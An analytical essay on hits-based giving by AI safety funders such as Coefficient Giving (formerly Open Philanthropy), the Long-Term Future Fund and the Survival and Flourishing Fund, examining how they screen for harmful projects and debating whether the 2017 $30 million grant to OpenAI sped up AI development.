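# Hits-based giving and the screening of harmful projects in longtermist philanthropy

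## Two kinds of failure a funder can risk

In hits-based giving, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, because a few very large successes can outweigh the failures. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, set out the approach in a 2016 essay and has followed it since. Other funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, give in much the same way, but they have also turned projects down because they might do harm. A funder that does both needs some way to tell which failures it can accept.

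Much of this giving is longtermist, meaning that it is based on the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks, since far more people may live in the centuries to come than are alive today. AI safety is a high priority for longtermist funders because a catastrophe that ended or crippled civilisation would also deprive those later people of a future. Coefficient Giving, which also works on nearer problems, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the dangers of AI on the page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*.

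### The arithmetic of a long shot

The case for hits-based giving rests on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a web page that draws on the 2016 essay, illustrates the idea with two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The second grant's expected value is also 500 deaths prevented (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000), so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

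Someone who could make only one grant in a lifetime might still hesitate. A large funder makes hundreds, so it is less likely to see every one fail. If ten such long shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty, it is about 0.5%. On average, forty-five of the fifty would do nothing and five would prevent 5,000 deaths each, for a total of 25,000, the same as fifty sure things. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, said in a short version of the 2016 essay that it would support even work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

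Real grants have many possible outcomes, and their odds are uncertain. Coefficient Giving expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as forecast, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. Statisticians call this pattern, in which rare extreme outcomes account for much of the total, a heavy tail. Hits-based funders' favorite historical example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution. Coefficient Giving credits that support with saving roughly a billion people from starvation. If even a small part of that credit is deserved, one such success justifies funding a very large number of grants that achieve nothing.

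Successes are harder to measure in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes one example. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a side project of some students who wanted a summer programme for future AI safety researchers. The programme became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes several cohorts a year, of around 100 people each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. Nobody can say how far those alumni's jobs have lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so the "5,000 deaths" in the formula is always a guess for an AI safety grant.

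Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and notes that failed bets "can have real costs". For both reasons, it will sometimes choose a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has the higher expected value on paper.

### Doing nothing and doing harm

The failures that Coefficient Giving lists are all of one kind, in which the money is spent and the world ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. Its funding for gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population, here mosquitoes that carry malaria) has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19, its grantees pressed for spending on pandemic preparedness, but legislators never authorised most of it. Some of the scientists it supports finish their projects without advancing their fields, and others never finish.

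That is a null failure, meaning a funded project that achieves nothing, so that only its cost is lost. That cost still matters, since the same $1 million could have gone to the sure thing and prevented 500 deaths. A harmful failure is a funded project that leaves the world worse off than if the funder had said no. A project can therefore achieve its founders' goal and still be a harmful failure, if achieving that goal turns out to be bad.

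Projects can be classified by which of the two kinds of failure they risk. A speculative project is likely to end in null failure but has little chance of causing harm. For example, a mathematician might ask for a year's salary to look for a proof that a certain way of training an AI system cannot produce hidden goals. She will very likely not find one, in which case the funder will have spent a year's salary and produced only some notes.

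A risky project is one with a real chance of harmful failure, whatever its chance of success. For example, a capable team might want to test whether AI models can help a novice make a biological weapon. To grade the models' answers, the team must first gather the correct ones into a single file. The test will probably work, and companies may well hold back a dangerous model because of it. This project is much more likely to succeed than the mathematician's, but it is also riskier, because someone could steal the file and use it to kill people.

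People who call a grant "high-risk" usually mean only that the project may not work, so the term doesn't distinguish projects that might do nothing from those that might do harm. An expected-value calculation can include harm as a negative number. For comparison with Coefficient Giving's pair, imagine a "double-edged grant", also of $1 million, with a 20% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, a 70% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of *causing* 5,000 deaths. Its expected value is 0.2 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as for the sure thing and the long shot. It is also twice as likely as the long shot to be a hit.

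Many people would still balk at the double-edged grant, partly because a mistake about its odds could make its expected value negative. Suppose the funder has been too optimistic about the long shot and its true chance of success is 5%. The expected value falls to 250 deaths prevented. That makes the grant a poor use of money, but no error about the odds of success could push its value below zero. Now suppose the funder has the odds of the double-edged grant the wrong way round, so that success has a 10% chance and disaster 20%. The expected value becomes minus 500, which is worse than if the money had achieved nothing.

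Making many grants is also less reassuring here. A funder who makes fifty independent double-edged grants is nearly certain to fund at least one hit, and has a better than 99% chance of causing at least one disaster. The expected total is still positive if the estimates were right, but a funder with optimistic models has some reason to doubt that they were.

### What an investor cannot lose

Defenders of hits-based giving often compare it to venture capital, which buys shares in young companies, most of which will fail. Coefficient Giving makes this comparison and says the approach arguably suits philanthropists even better than investors, since philanthropists can pursue long-term goals without needing a financial return. The comparison holds for projects that fail by achieving nothing, but not for projects that cause harm.

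Suppose an investor puts $1 million of her own money into each of twenty start-ups. Nineteen go bankrupt and the last returns $50 million, so she has turned $20 million into $50 million. Had all twenty gone bankrupt, she would have lost $20 million. Under limited liability, shareholders do not ordinarily owe a company's debts, so the most she can lose on each investment is what she paid for the shares, while her possible gains have no limit. She therefore doesn't need to worry much about how a start-up fails.

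A philanthropist who makes twenty grants of $1 million has no such limit on losses. If one grant does good worth $50 million and another does harm worth $60 million, the programme has left the world worse off, even before counting the $20 million spent. A disaster from the double-edged grant does damage worth ten times the stake, since preventing 5,000 deaths at the sure thing's price of $2,000 each would cost $10 million.

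Start-ups can also do harm. A company may poison a river and then go bankrupt, leaving the people downstream with losses far larger than anything its investors put in. The investors' return excludes those losses, so investors can lose no more than they put in. A philanthropist's return consists of effects on other people, so it includes any harm a project does. A philanthropist who adopts an investor's attitude to failure therefore makes a mistake, because the philanthropist's losses have no such limit.

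Good Ventures prefers the metaphor of a baseball player who swings for a home run and accepts more strikeouts. This metaphor has the same gap, because a strikeout adds an out but never takes away runs the team has already scored.

Good Ventures also observes that it is harder to learn from giving when failures are common, because one more failure is unsurprising. A funder who expects nine in ten grants to disappoint may treat a harmful failure like any other, unless someone checks for harm.

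### The funders

The largest sums discussed below came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names both as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the foundation held roughly $10 billion in late 2025, and Moskovitz personally had about another $11 billion. By then the couple had given away more than $4 billion. The staff of Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, find and judge projects and recommend almost all of the couple's grants.

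Coefficient Giving reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, however, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Within AI safety, Coefficient Giving is still far larger than any other funder discussed here, so applicants it rejects will find it hard to replace the money elsewhere.

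The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. It belonged to EA Funds, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. By EA Funds' count, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. Arguing for the fund in late 2024, one of its managers said it backed early-stage researchers, people changing careers, and "weirder" projects that other funders found too unconventional.

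The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explains that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He also writes that many of the grants they had been most excited about created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. This danger to the funder should be distinguished from harmful failure, because a lawsuit or a bad headline makes the world worse only if the damage spreads to other people's work. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which plans to make grants typically below $150,000. The successor is as committed to hits as the LTFF was. EA Funds tells donors to expect most grants to return little or nothing, with "the occasional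 home run" making up for the rest.

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has helped him direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. The fund asks a panel of outside evaluators to estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software turns the answers into proposed grants, which he can adjust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2025 total at $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million the organisers had forecast. That round nearly equals everything the Long-Term Future Fund has given out since 2017. A forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause, using their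 websites, and found that about 86% of the money went to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026, with results to come through the autumn.

These funders share some of their donors and evaluators, and all of them have accepted that many grants will achieve nothing. They have had to decide case by case what to do about grants that might do harm. How did they reconcile their willingness to fund long shots with their decisions to reject some grants, and where did they fail to? Does a small chance of very large harm call for a separate test, or should it be counted in the expected-value calculation like any other outcome?

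## Open Philanthropy's rule on worst cases, 2016 to 2026

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, published *Hits-based giving* on 4 April 2016. Most of the essay defends grants that will probably achieve nothing, but a few lines deal with grants that might do damage. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving more than nine years later and still uses a version of those lines.

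In *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record*, Karnofsky (2012) weighed how much a project might achieve against how likely it was to work. He preferred good odds to a large upside if he could have only one, and he did not consider that a project might make things worse. By 2016 he had come to favour the large upside and had begun to ask about harm.

### Three arguments for hits

Karnofsky argues first from history, citing the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the conservative legal movement in the United States. According to one historian, Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was the only funder of crucial early research on the pill. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Karnofsky, says the researchers needed $40,000. In the legal movement, conservative donors funded long-term work without being able to predict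 whether it would succeed, and ended up changing how the American legal profession operates.

Karnofsky notes in passing that he chose these examples for the size of their impact, not for whether it was positive. This matters most for the legal movement, because someone who thinks it made American law worse would call the same grants harmful failures. The history therefore supports the claim that a donor can change a great deal with little money, but it doesn't show that the changes are usually good. Karnofsky seems to have known this, since he told Wiblin that philanthropy had changed the world "for the better and for the worse".

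He also concedes in a footnote that the examples may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that succeeded. He answers that he did not search a huge field, because each of these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before the gift. This gives some reassurance about the number of donors, but not about how many failed grants each of them made. It also doesn't address harm, because Open Philanthropy was looking for philanthropy's great successes and would not have found its disasters that way.

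The next argument is comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can pay for unproven, slow or hard-to-explain ideas that other institutions tend to avoid. This is a good reason to fund long shots, but also a reason to check for harm, because the voters and shareholders who would have blocked a long shot might also have blocked a dangerous project.

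Karnofsky's last argument is that hits-based giving resembles venture capital, and he cites *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the investor Paul Graham. As the previous section explained, the comparison fails for projects that can do harm, because an investor can lose only the money invested.

### The safeguards that Karnofsky rejects

The essay then lists seven principles that Karnofsky thinks are sound in much other decision-making but wrong for hits-based giving. A funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of experts. It should be willing to take controversial positions and to fund one side of a dispute. It should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and echo chambers. It should accept that it will look overconfident and underinformed, and that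 there is some real risk that it is.

He keeps weaker versions of several of these. He would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with Open Philanthropy about a topic. Staff must tell the people who approve grants about their ties to the applicant, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who have no such ties.

Karnofsky rejects a principle if it would systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable. This test is sensible when the worst a grant can do is achieve nothing. A rule requiring strong evidence would probably have stopped McCormick, and a funder who drops the rule only wastes some grants.

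But these principles also stop some harmful projects. Experts may oppose a plan because they think it won't work or will hurt people, and organised opponents sometimes include the people it would hurt. Karnofsky's test counts the hits a safeguard would block but not the harms it would prevent. A firm rule against funding anything that could do great damage would also fail the test, because a project powerful enough to transform a society for the better could often transform it for the worse. A funder that relaxes all seven principles needs some other protection against harm.

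### The best and worst plausible cases

That protection is a principle headed "Consider the best and worst plausible cases". Karnofsky writes that a funder would ideally assign a probability to every imaginable outcome and calculate the expected value. Since nobody can do this in practice, staff can approximate it with two scenarios. The best plausible case is the impact a project would have if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and the worst is the damage it could do if it were misguided.

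The best case is a proxy for the project's importance, which helps staff decide whether to fund it. Open Philanthropy had already used spreadsheets to estimate the value of major policy changes in this way. The worst case indicates how cautiously to approach the project and how much work to put into exploring counterarguments "before going forward". Karnofsky does not specify a level of damage at which staff should reject an applicant.

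The double-edged grant from the previous section has a 20% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 10% chance of causing 5,000. Under the 2016 principle, the worst case is a reason to investigate further. If the investigation doesn't change the odds, the expected value is still positive, and the principle doesn't require staff to refuse. If staff find that disaster is more likely than success, the expected value is negative and they should refuse, but they would have done so without any principle about worst cases.

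Another problem with using two scenarios in place of a full calculation is that it leaves out probabilities. A one-in-three chance of a disaster and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same disaster produce the same worst case, unless somebody decides that the second isn't "plausible". The definition of "plausible" matters a great deal for AI safety, where much of the argument is about catastrophes of low or unknown probability, but Karnofsky doesn't give one.

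Karnofsky sets firmer limits in the essay's closing part, where he distinguishes a hits-based mentality from arrogance. A bold funder, he says, must still respect the people it deals with and avoid deception, coercion and other breaches of common-sense ethics. He thinks people convinced of their own contrarian ideas have done a great deal of harm by ignoring such limits, in the worst cases through violence.

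These limits apply to how a funder and its staff behave, regardless of expected value. They would rule out lying to a legislator to get a good law passed, but not an honest, legal grant to a research group whose discoveries turn out to be dangerous. Most of the harms that worry AI safety funders could happen that second way.

### The rewrite of 2025

Coefficient Giving's current page on hits-based giving is undated but appears to date from late 2025. Klemin (2025) listed it among the organisation's newly published explainers on 19 December, in the first *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* since the name change. The organisation has treated at least one other old post differently, keeping Karnofsky's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* on its site under a note that some of the content may be outdated. According to the note, Karnofsky left in April 2024, so the hits-based giving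 page was rewritten after his departure.

| | Essay of April 2016 | Page of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical hits | Green Revolution, the pill, conservative legal movement | Green Revolution, the pill, Salk's polio vaccine |
| Caveat that the examples show size, not benefit | Present | Absent |
| Arguments for hits | History, comparative advantage, venture capital | The same three, plus the claim that other funders neglect high-risk ideas |
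| Role of the worst case | Sets the level of caution and the search for counterarguments | Helps staff gauge risk, and should be "acceptable" |
| Cost of failed bets, and bias in estimates | No equivalent | Failed bets "can have real costs"; estimates are more often too optimistic |
| Applicants' goals | Strong leaders, with few or no strings attached | No grant if staff are unsure what success would look like |
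| Conflicts of interest and echo chambers | Long discussion, with precautions | Absent |
| Deception and coercion | Forbidden | Absent |
| Forecasts | Absent | Staff forecast a grant's odds of success and track the results |

Several of these changes make the page more cautious. Coefficient Giving now acknowledges that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome. Its remarks on optimism and the cost of failed bets favour safer grants, whereas Karnofsky had expected the arithmetic to favour riskier ones fairly often. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, describes a similar change of mind in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He used to think a funder should choose either well-studied charities or long shots and nothing in between, but now thinks high-impact grants can lie anywhere along that range. However, both he and the page use "risk" mainly to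 mean the chance that a grant won't work.

The new page's one example of a bad outcome is a poorly executed advocacy campaign that sets back its own policy goal, which is a good one. Karnofsky's 2016 phrase about the damage a project could do if it were misguided also covered a campaign that succeeds but turns out to have been a mistake. The new page still uses the words "badly misguided", but someone who learned the rule from the example would look for incompetent applicants and might miss a competent one with a harmful goal.

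The new historical examples make that mistake easier. The page now cites Jonas Salk's polio vaccine instead of the conservative legal movement, so it no longer has an example whose value depends on the reader's politics. It also has no reminder that a large effect can be bad, although it still defines hits as cases where modest funding "catalyzed dramatic change", which would describe a disaster equally well.

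The deleted passage on deception and coercion was the only part of the 2016 essay that forbade anything regardless of the expected value. Its removal does not mean that the organisation has dropped the rule. The long discussion of conflicts of interest is also gone, though the organisation has become stricter about financial conflicts elsewhere. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that any shares it obtained by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets.

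The page describes three of the organisation's own hits: corporate pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, the campaign to relax American zoning laws, and David Baker's work on protein design, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. None of the hits or disappointments on the page comes from AI safety, though Baker's laboratory did use AI to design proteins.

The omission is odd, because Berger's March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving includes AI safety among the organisation's biggest wins, in a list that staff drew up for the November renaming. Berger claims that the organisation "jumpstarted the field" by funding people who went on to do important work. The growth of a profession is harder to see than the results on the hits page, such as a Nobel Prize or a new housing law. But AI is also where the worst cases are largest, so readers get no example of the worst-case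 rule being applied where it matters most.

### Counting the hits and the harms

Karnofsky's figure of "more than 90% likely to fail" describes the odds he was willing to accept, but people sometimes mistake it for a measured failure rate. Wildeford (2016) came close to this mistake in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, where he described the approach as one in which 90% of grants have zero impact. He also made the most concrete attempt to find the actual failure rate.

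Peter Wildeford, a member of the effective altruism movement, found hits-based giving plausible but worried that a funder with poor judgement would in effect be choosing at random, and that an average project in a promising field might well do less good than a proven health charity. He also suspected that success stories from venture capital reflected survivorship bias, and that incentives were worse among non-profits. In December 2016 he offered $1,500 to anyone who could settle the matter to his satisfaction. One suggestion was to take the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and divide the total good done by their largest hits by their total spending. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, he would be fairly convinced.

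A volunteer took on the project in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague worked out a more detailed plan. The volunteer would list the twenty largest funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, and score each from 1 for "proven evidence-backed" to 5 for "hits based". The comparison would include the five largest at each end of the scale. From each funder's ten biggest grants, the volunteer would choose two that looked likely to have had the most impact and two that looked average. Wildeford and his colleague would then rank all forty grants without knowing who had paid for them. They expected this to take about 70 hours and raised the fee to $2,000.

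The study failed for lack of data. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that existing records typically began after 2000.

Even with complete records, the second design would have revealed little about harm, because the volunteer was to pick likely successes and average grants and leave out the ones that looked worst. A random sample would have been better, though forty grants is a small sample for this purpose. If one grant in twenty did serious harm, a random sample of forty would contain no harmful grants about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

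Judging whether the strategy works requires counting the harmful grants as well as the hits. Suppose one grant in ten prevents 5,000 deaths, as in Karnofsky's example, and one in twenty causes 5,000. The average grant then prevents a net 250 deaths (0.1 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 5,000), half the 500 that a reviewer would calculate by counting only the successes.

At an event in December 2017, Karnofsky said that he expected many grants to "dramatically fail" (GiveWell 2018). He added that Open Philanthropy had not established that hits-based giving was better than giving to GiveWell's recommended charities, and might never do so. Its staff had just begun reviewing whole portfolios of grants and comparing the results with their earlier predictions.

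Open Philanthropy later published statistics on the accuracy of those predictions. These can show whether staff are overconfident about a grant's chances of success, but not how often grants did harm, unless staff also predicted harms and checked whether they happened. In his 2026 letter, Berger celebrates the successes but gives no number for grants that failed or did harm.

### A screen or a prompt for research

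In 2016, the worst-case rule was a prompt for more research. It could lead to a refusal only if that research lowered the estimate of a grant's value. The 2025 version sounds more like a screen, because it has staff aim for projects where "the worst case is acceptable", which implies that some worst cases are not.

Coefficient Giving doesn't say what it means by an "acceptable" worst case. If a worst case is acceptable whenever the possible benefits outweigh it, the double-edged grant passes, and the word adds nothing to an expected-value calculation. If the word means that some harms are too large to risk whatever the upside, the grant may fail. Coefficient Giving is more exact elsewhere on the same page, which says that staff do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like, and that every grant must clear a "bar for impact", the minimum expected return. It sets no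 comparable threshold for harm, and neither the essay nor the page names a grant that the organisation turned down because of its worst case.

Karnofsky described something like a screen in his 2017 talk. Program officers, the specialists who ran each cause, could spend about 10% of their grant money with very little justification, provided that he and Cari Tuna saw no "major red flags". Open Philanthropy was then giving $100 million to $200 million a year, so if every officer had used the full allowance, $10 million to $20 million a year would have been approved this way. He didn't say what counted as a red flag, which might have meant a danger to the public or just an applicant with a bad reputation.

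The rule takes time to apply, and Coefficient Giving is now trying to spend less time on each grant. Berger wrote in March 2026 that growth would bring a "somewhat appropriate" temptation towards caution, and that he wanted to keep making bets that seem weird. He proposed shorter investigations for lower-risk grants, which fits the 2016 principle as long as "lower-risk" refers to the risk of doing harm and not only to the risk of achieving nothing.

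Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025. The AI team has since shortened its investigations further and removed steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The post identifies staff time as the main limit on further growth, which makes it easy to neglect a rule that mainly requires more of it.

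Quick approval can be reasonable. Twelve days after the first conversation, the team approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If such an institute fails, it will most likely be because the mathematicians prove nothing useful, so a long search for hidden dangers would probably have wasted time. Approving a project with a much larger worst case as quickly would be more worrying. According to the post, the team cut steps especially for grants "clearly above our bar", but that bar measures expected impact, and a grant can clear it easily and still have a terrible worst case. The post does not mention a separate check for those grants.

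## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and other funding that could speed up AI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded in 2015. OpenAI wanted to build advanced AI and make it safe. Even if the grant worked as OpenAI hoped, it might do harm by bringing powerful AI sooner and leaving the world less time to prepare.

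### The terms of the grant

The grant would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join its board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for basic research, for analysis of the policy problems AI might create, and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

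OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that employed top researchers, was advancing the state of the art and was explicitly trying to build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, best fitted that description. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It defended the size of the grant with hits-based reasoning, saying it was willing to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact.

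Open Philanthropy stated one substantive reservation. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be a mistake if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had become more cautious about openness, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

The main text of Open Philanthropy's grant announcement doesn't discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy even counted progress in OpenAI's favour, since one of its questions for later reviews was whether OpenAI still looked likely to make progress toward transformative AI. People at Open Philanthropy may still have worried about acceleration without saying so in the announcement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and Open Philanthropy said it would be too hard to communicate its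 full thinking about the size of the grant. It also planned to ask, before any renewal, whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help, which suggests it saw that OpenAI might do harm.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could discount Open Philanthropy's judgement because of these ties, but they had no independent judgement to use instead. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best laboratories to be close to largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI.

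### The harms that Karnofsky foresaw

Open Philanthropy had considered that its AI grants might do harm before it gave OpenAI anything. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he considered AI a cause where it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. He worried mainly that publicizing AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which he believed had already happened to some degree. Bad coverage could then lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. People with grants to study misuse would also have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. And if Open Philanthropy promoted research that leading scientists didn't respect, other people might take the whole subject less seriously.

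All of these are ways that warnings about AI could backfire. Karnofsky did not list the opposite danger, that a safety funder might help someone build AI faster. He counted slower AI development among the downsides of regulation, because he thought the systems of 2016 posed few risks and did significant good. He expected further progress to be good on the whole. Someone with those views could reasonably see a little acceleration as harmless or even slightly beneficial.

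The same paper also contains most of the argument for worrying about the grant. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions, and that rapid, unexpected progress would make every other risk harder to handle. These concerns raise the question of whether giving $30 million to one of the two leading laboratories would make a race more likely.

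Karnofsky tried to avoid doing harm by staying in close touch with the people who knew most. By the time he wrote, his team had asked 35 AI researchers outside its existing circle for conversations and had held 25. This was a good way to learn whether a public campaign would offend scientists, but a worse way to learn whether AI research was moving too fast, because most of the people consulted were doing that research. Staying in close touch also gave a funder reason to build the kind of ties that Open Philanthropy later had to disclose. Karnofsky recognised part of this problem, and listed among his reservations that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement might be reinforcing his views.

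### Influence and endorsement

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. By then he agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the dangers than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

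His general rule was to investigate possible harms until further work stopped being worthwhile, then go ahead if the benefits still seemed larger. He thought it irresponsible to enter a field on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be wrong, but he did not aim to avoid harm at all costs. This rule is in effect the same as the 2016 principle about worst cases.

Critics had objected almost immediately. In April 2017 Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the grant was a mistake whether or not OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence. If it was, he wrote, OpenAI had turned DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race, and each laboratory would be tempted to skip safety checks for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI would also help less careful groups catch up by publishing its results. If the research was not leading there, which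 Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would attract money, talent and attention that should have gone to groups working directly on the long-run problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Hoffman belonged to the same small circle and had once shared a house with Christiano.

Several of Hoffman's readers thought he had exaggerated OpenAI's part in the race. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu also had large AI laboratories. Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to start a race, because its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had embarrassed countries where people had played the game for centuries. He thought that if a race was coming anyway, the best hope was to make progress on safety as fast as possible, and that OpenAI would help. Another commenter expected researchers to listen more readily to safety arguments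 from an organisation that was also doing impressive technical work.

Schreiber's point weakens the claim that OpenAI caused the race, but a grant can still do harm by making an existing race slightly worse. Schreiber's point also doesn't address endorsement, which Hoffman (2017) discussed later the same month in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in funding OpenAI had announced, so some people thought Open Philanthropy had bought its seat cheaply. Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously the approval of the largest funder of AI safety.

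A commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. Hoffman had in mind people who would take up the subject a year later, see OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's safety portfolio, and conclude that helping OpenAI was a way to make AI safe. Later critics say this happened, and that safety-minded people spent years at OpenAI making its systems more capable. If the grant's implied approval sent even a few dozen good engineers there, their work could easily have been worth more than the grant's $30 million. Nobody has measured how many of them would have gone anyway.

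### What the money changed

Another reader of Hoffman's pointed out that the $1 billion was a pledge, and that OpenAI might have had far less money on hand. OpenAI's spending suggests that this matters, because Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its 2017 expenses. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which puts the total at roughly $32 million. In early 2018 it announced that Musk was leaving the board and that it was looking for more funders to pay for additional staff and computing power, so its founders' pledges evidently weren't enough for its plans.

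Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, has argued that it made little difference to OpenAI's speed. He puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". After reviewing correspondence from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next funding round before 2019. Alternatively, its other donors might have given more. He hopes the grant slowed AI down and doubts that it sped AI up. He also recalls that Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation and did not need the deal.

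One of Moskovitz's critics answered that such research depends on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to bring in large investors. If OpenAI could have afforded only 20 draws without the grant, its chance of at least one success was 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The grant's 30 extra draws raise that to 40%. If OpenAI could have afforded 200 draws without the grant, the same 30 raise the chance only from 87% to 90%. So the grant's effect depends mainly on how much other money OpenAI could have raised.

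Moskovitz thinks OpenAI could have raised plenty of money. He considers the urn a bad analogy because he sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and saw it raise money with a good story and small milestones. He knows more than most people about how laboratories find investors, but he is also defending his own grant. It is very hard to dispute that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it had already been running for more than a year. It is plausible but untested that the grant delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors. If it did, it did so by giving OpenAI more money to spend on research in the meantime.

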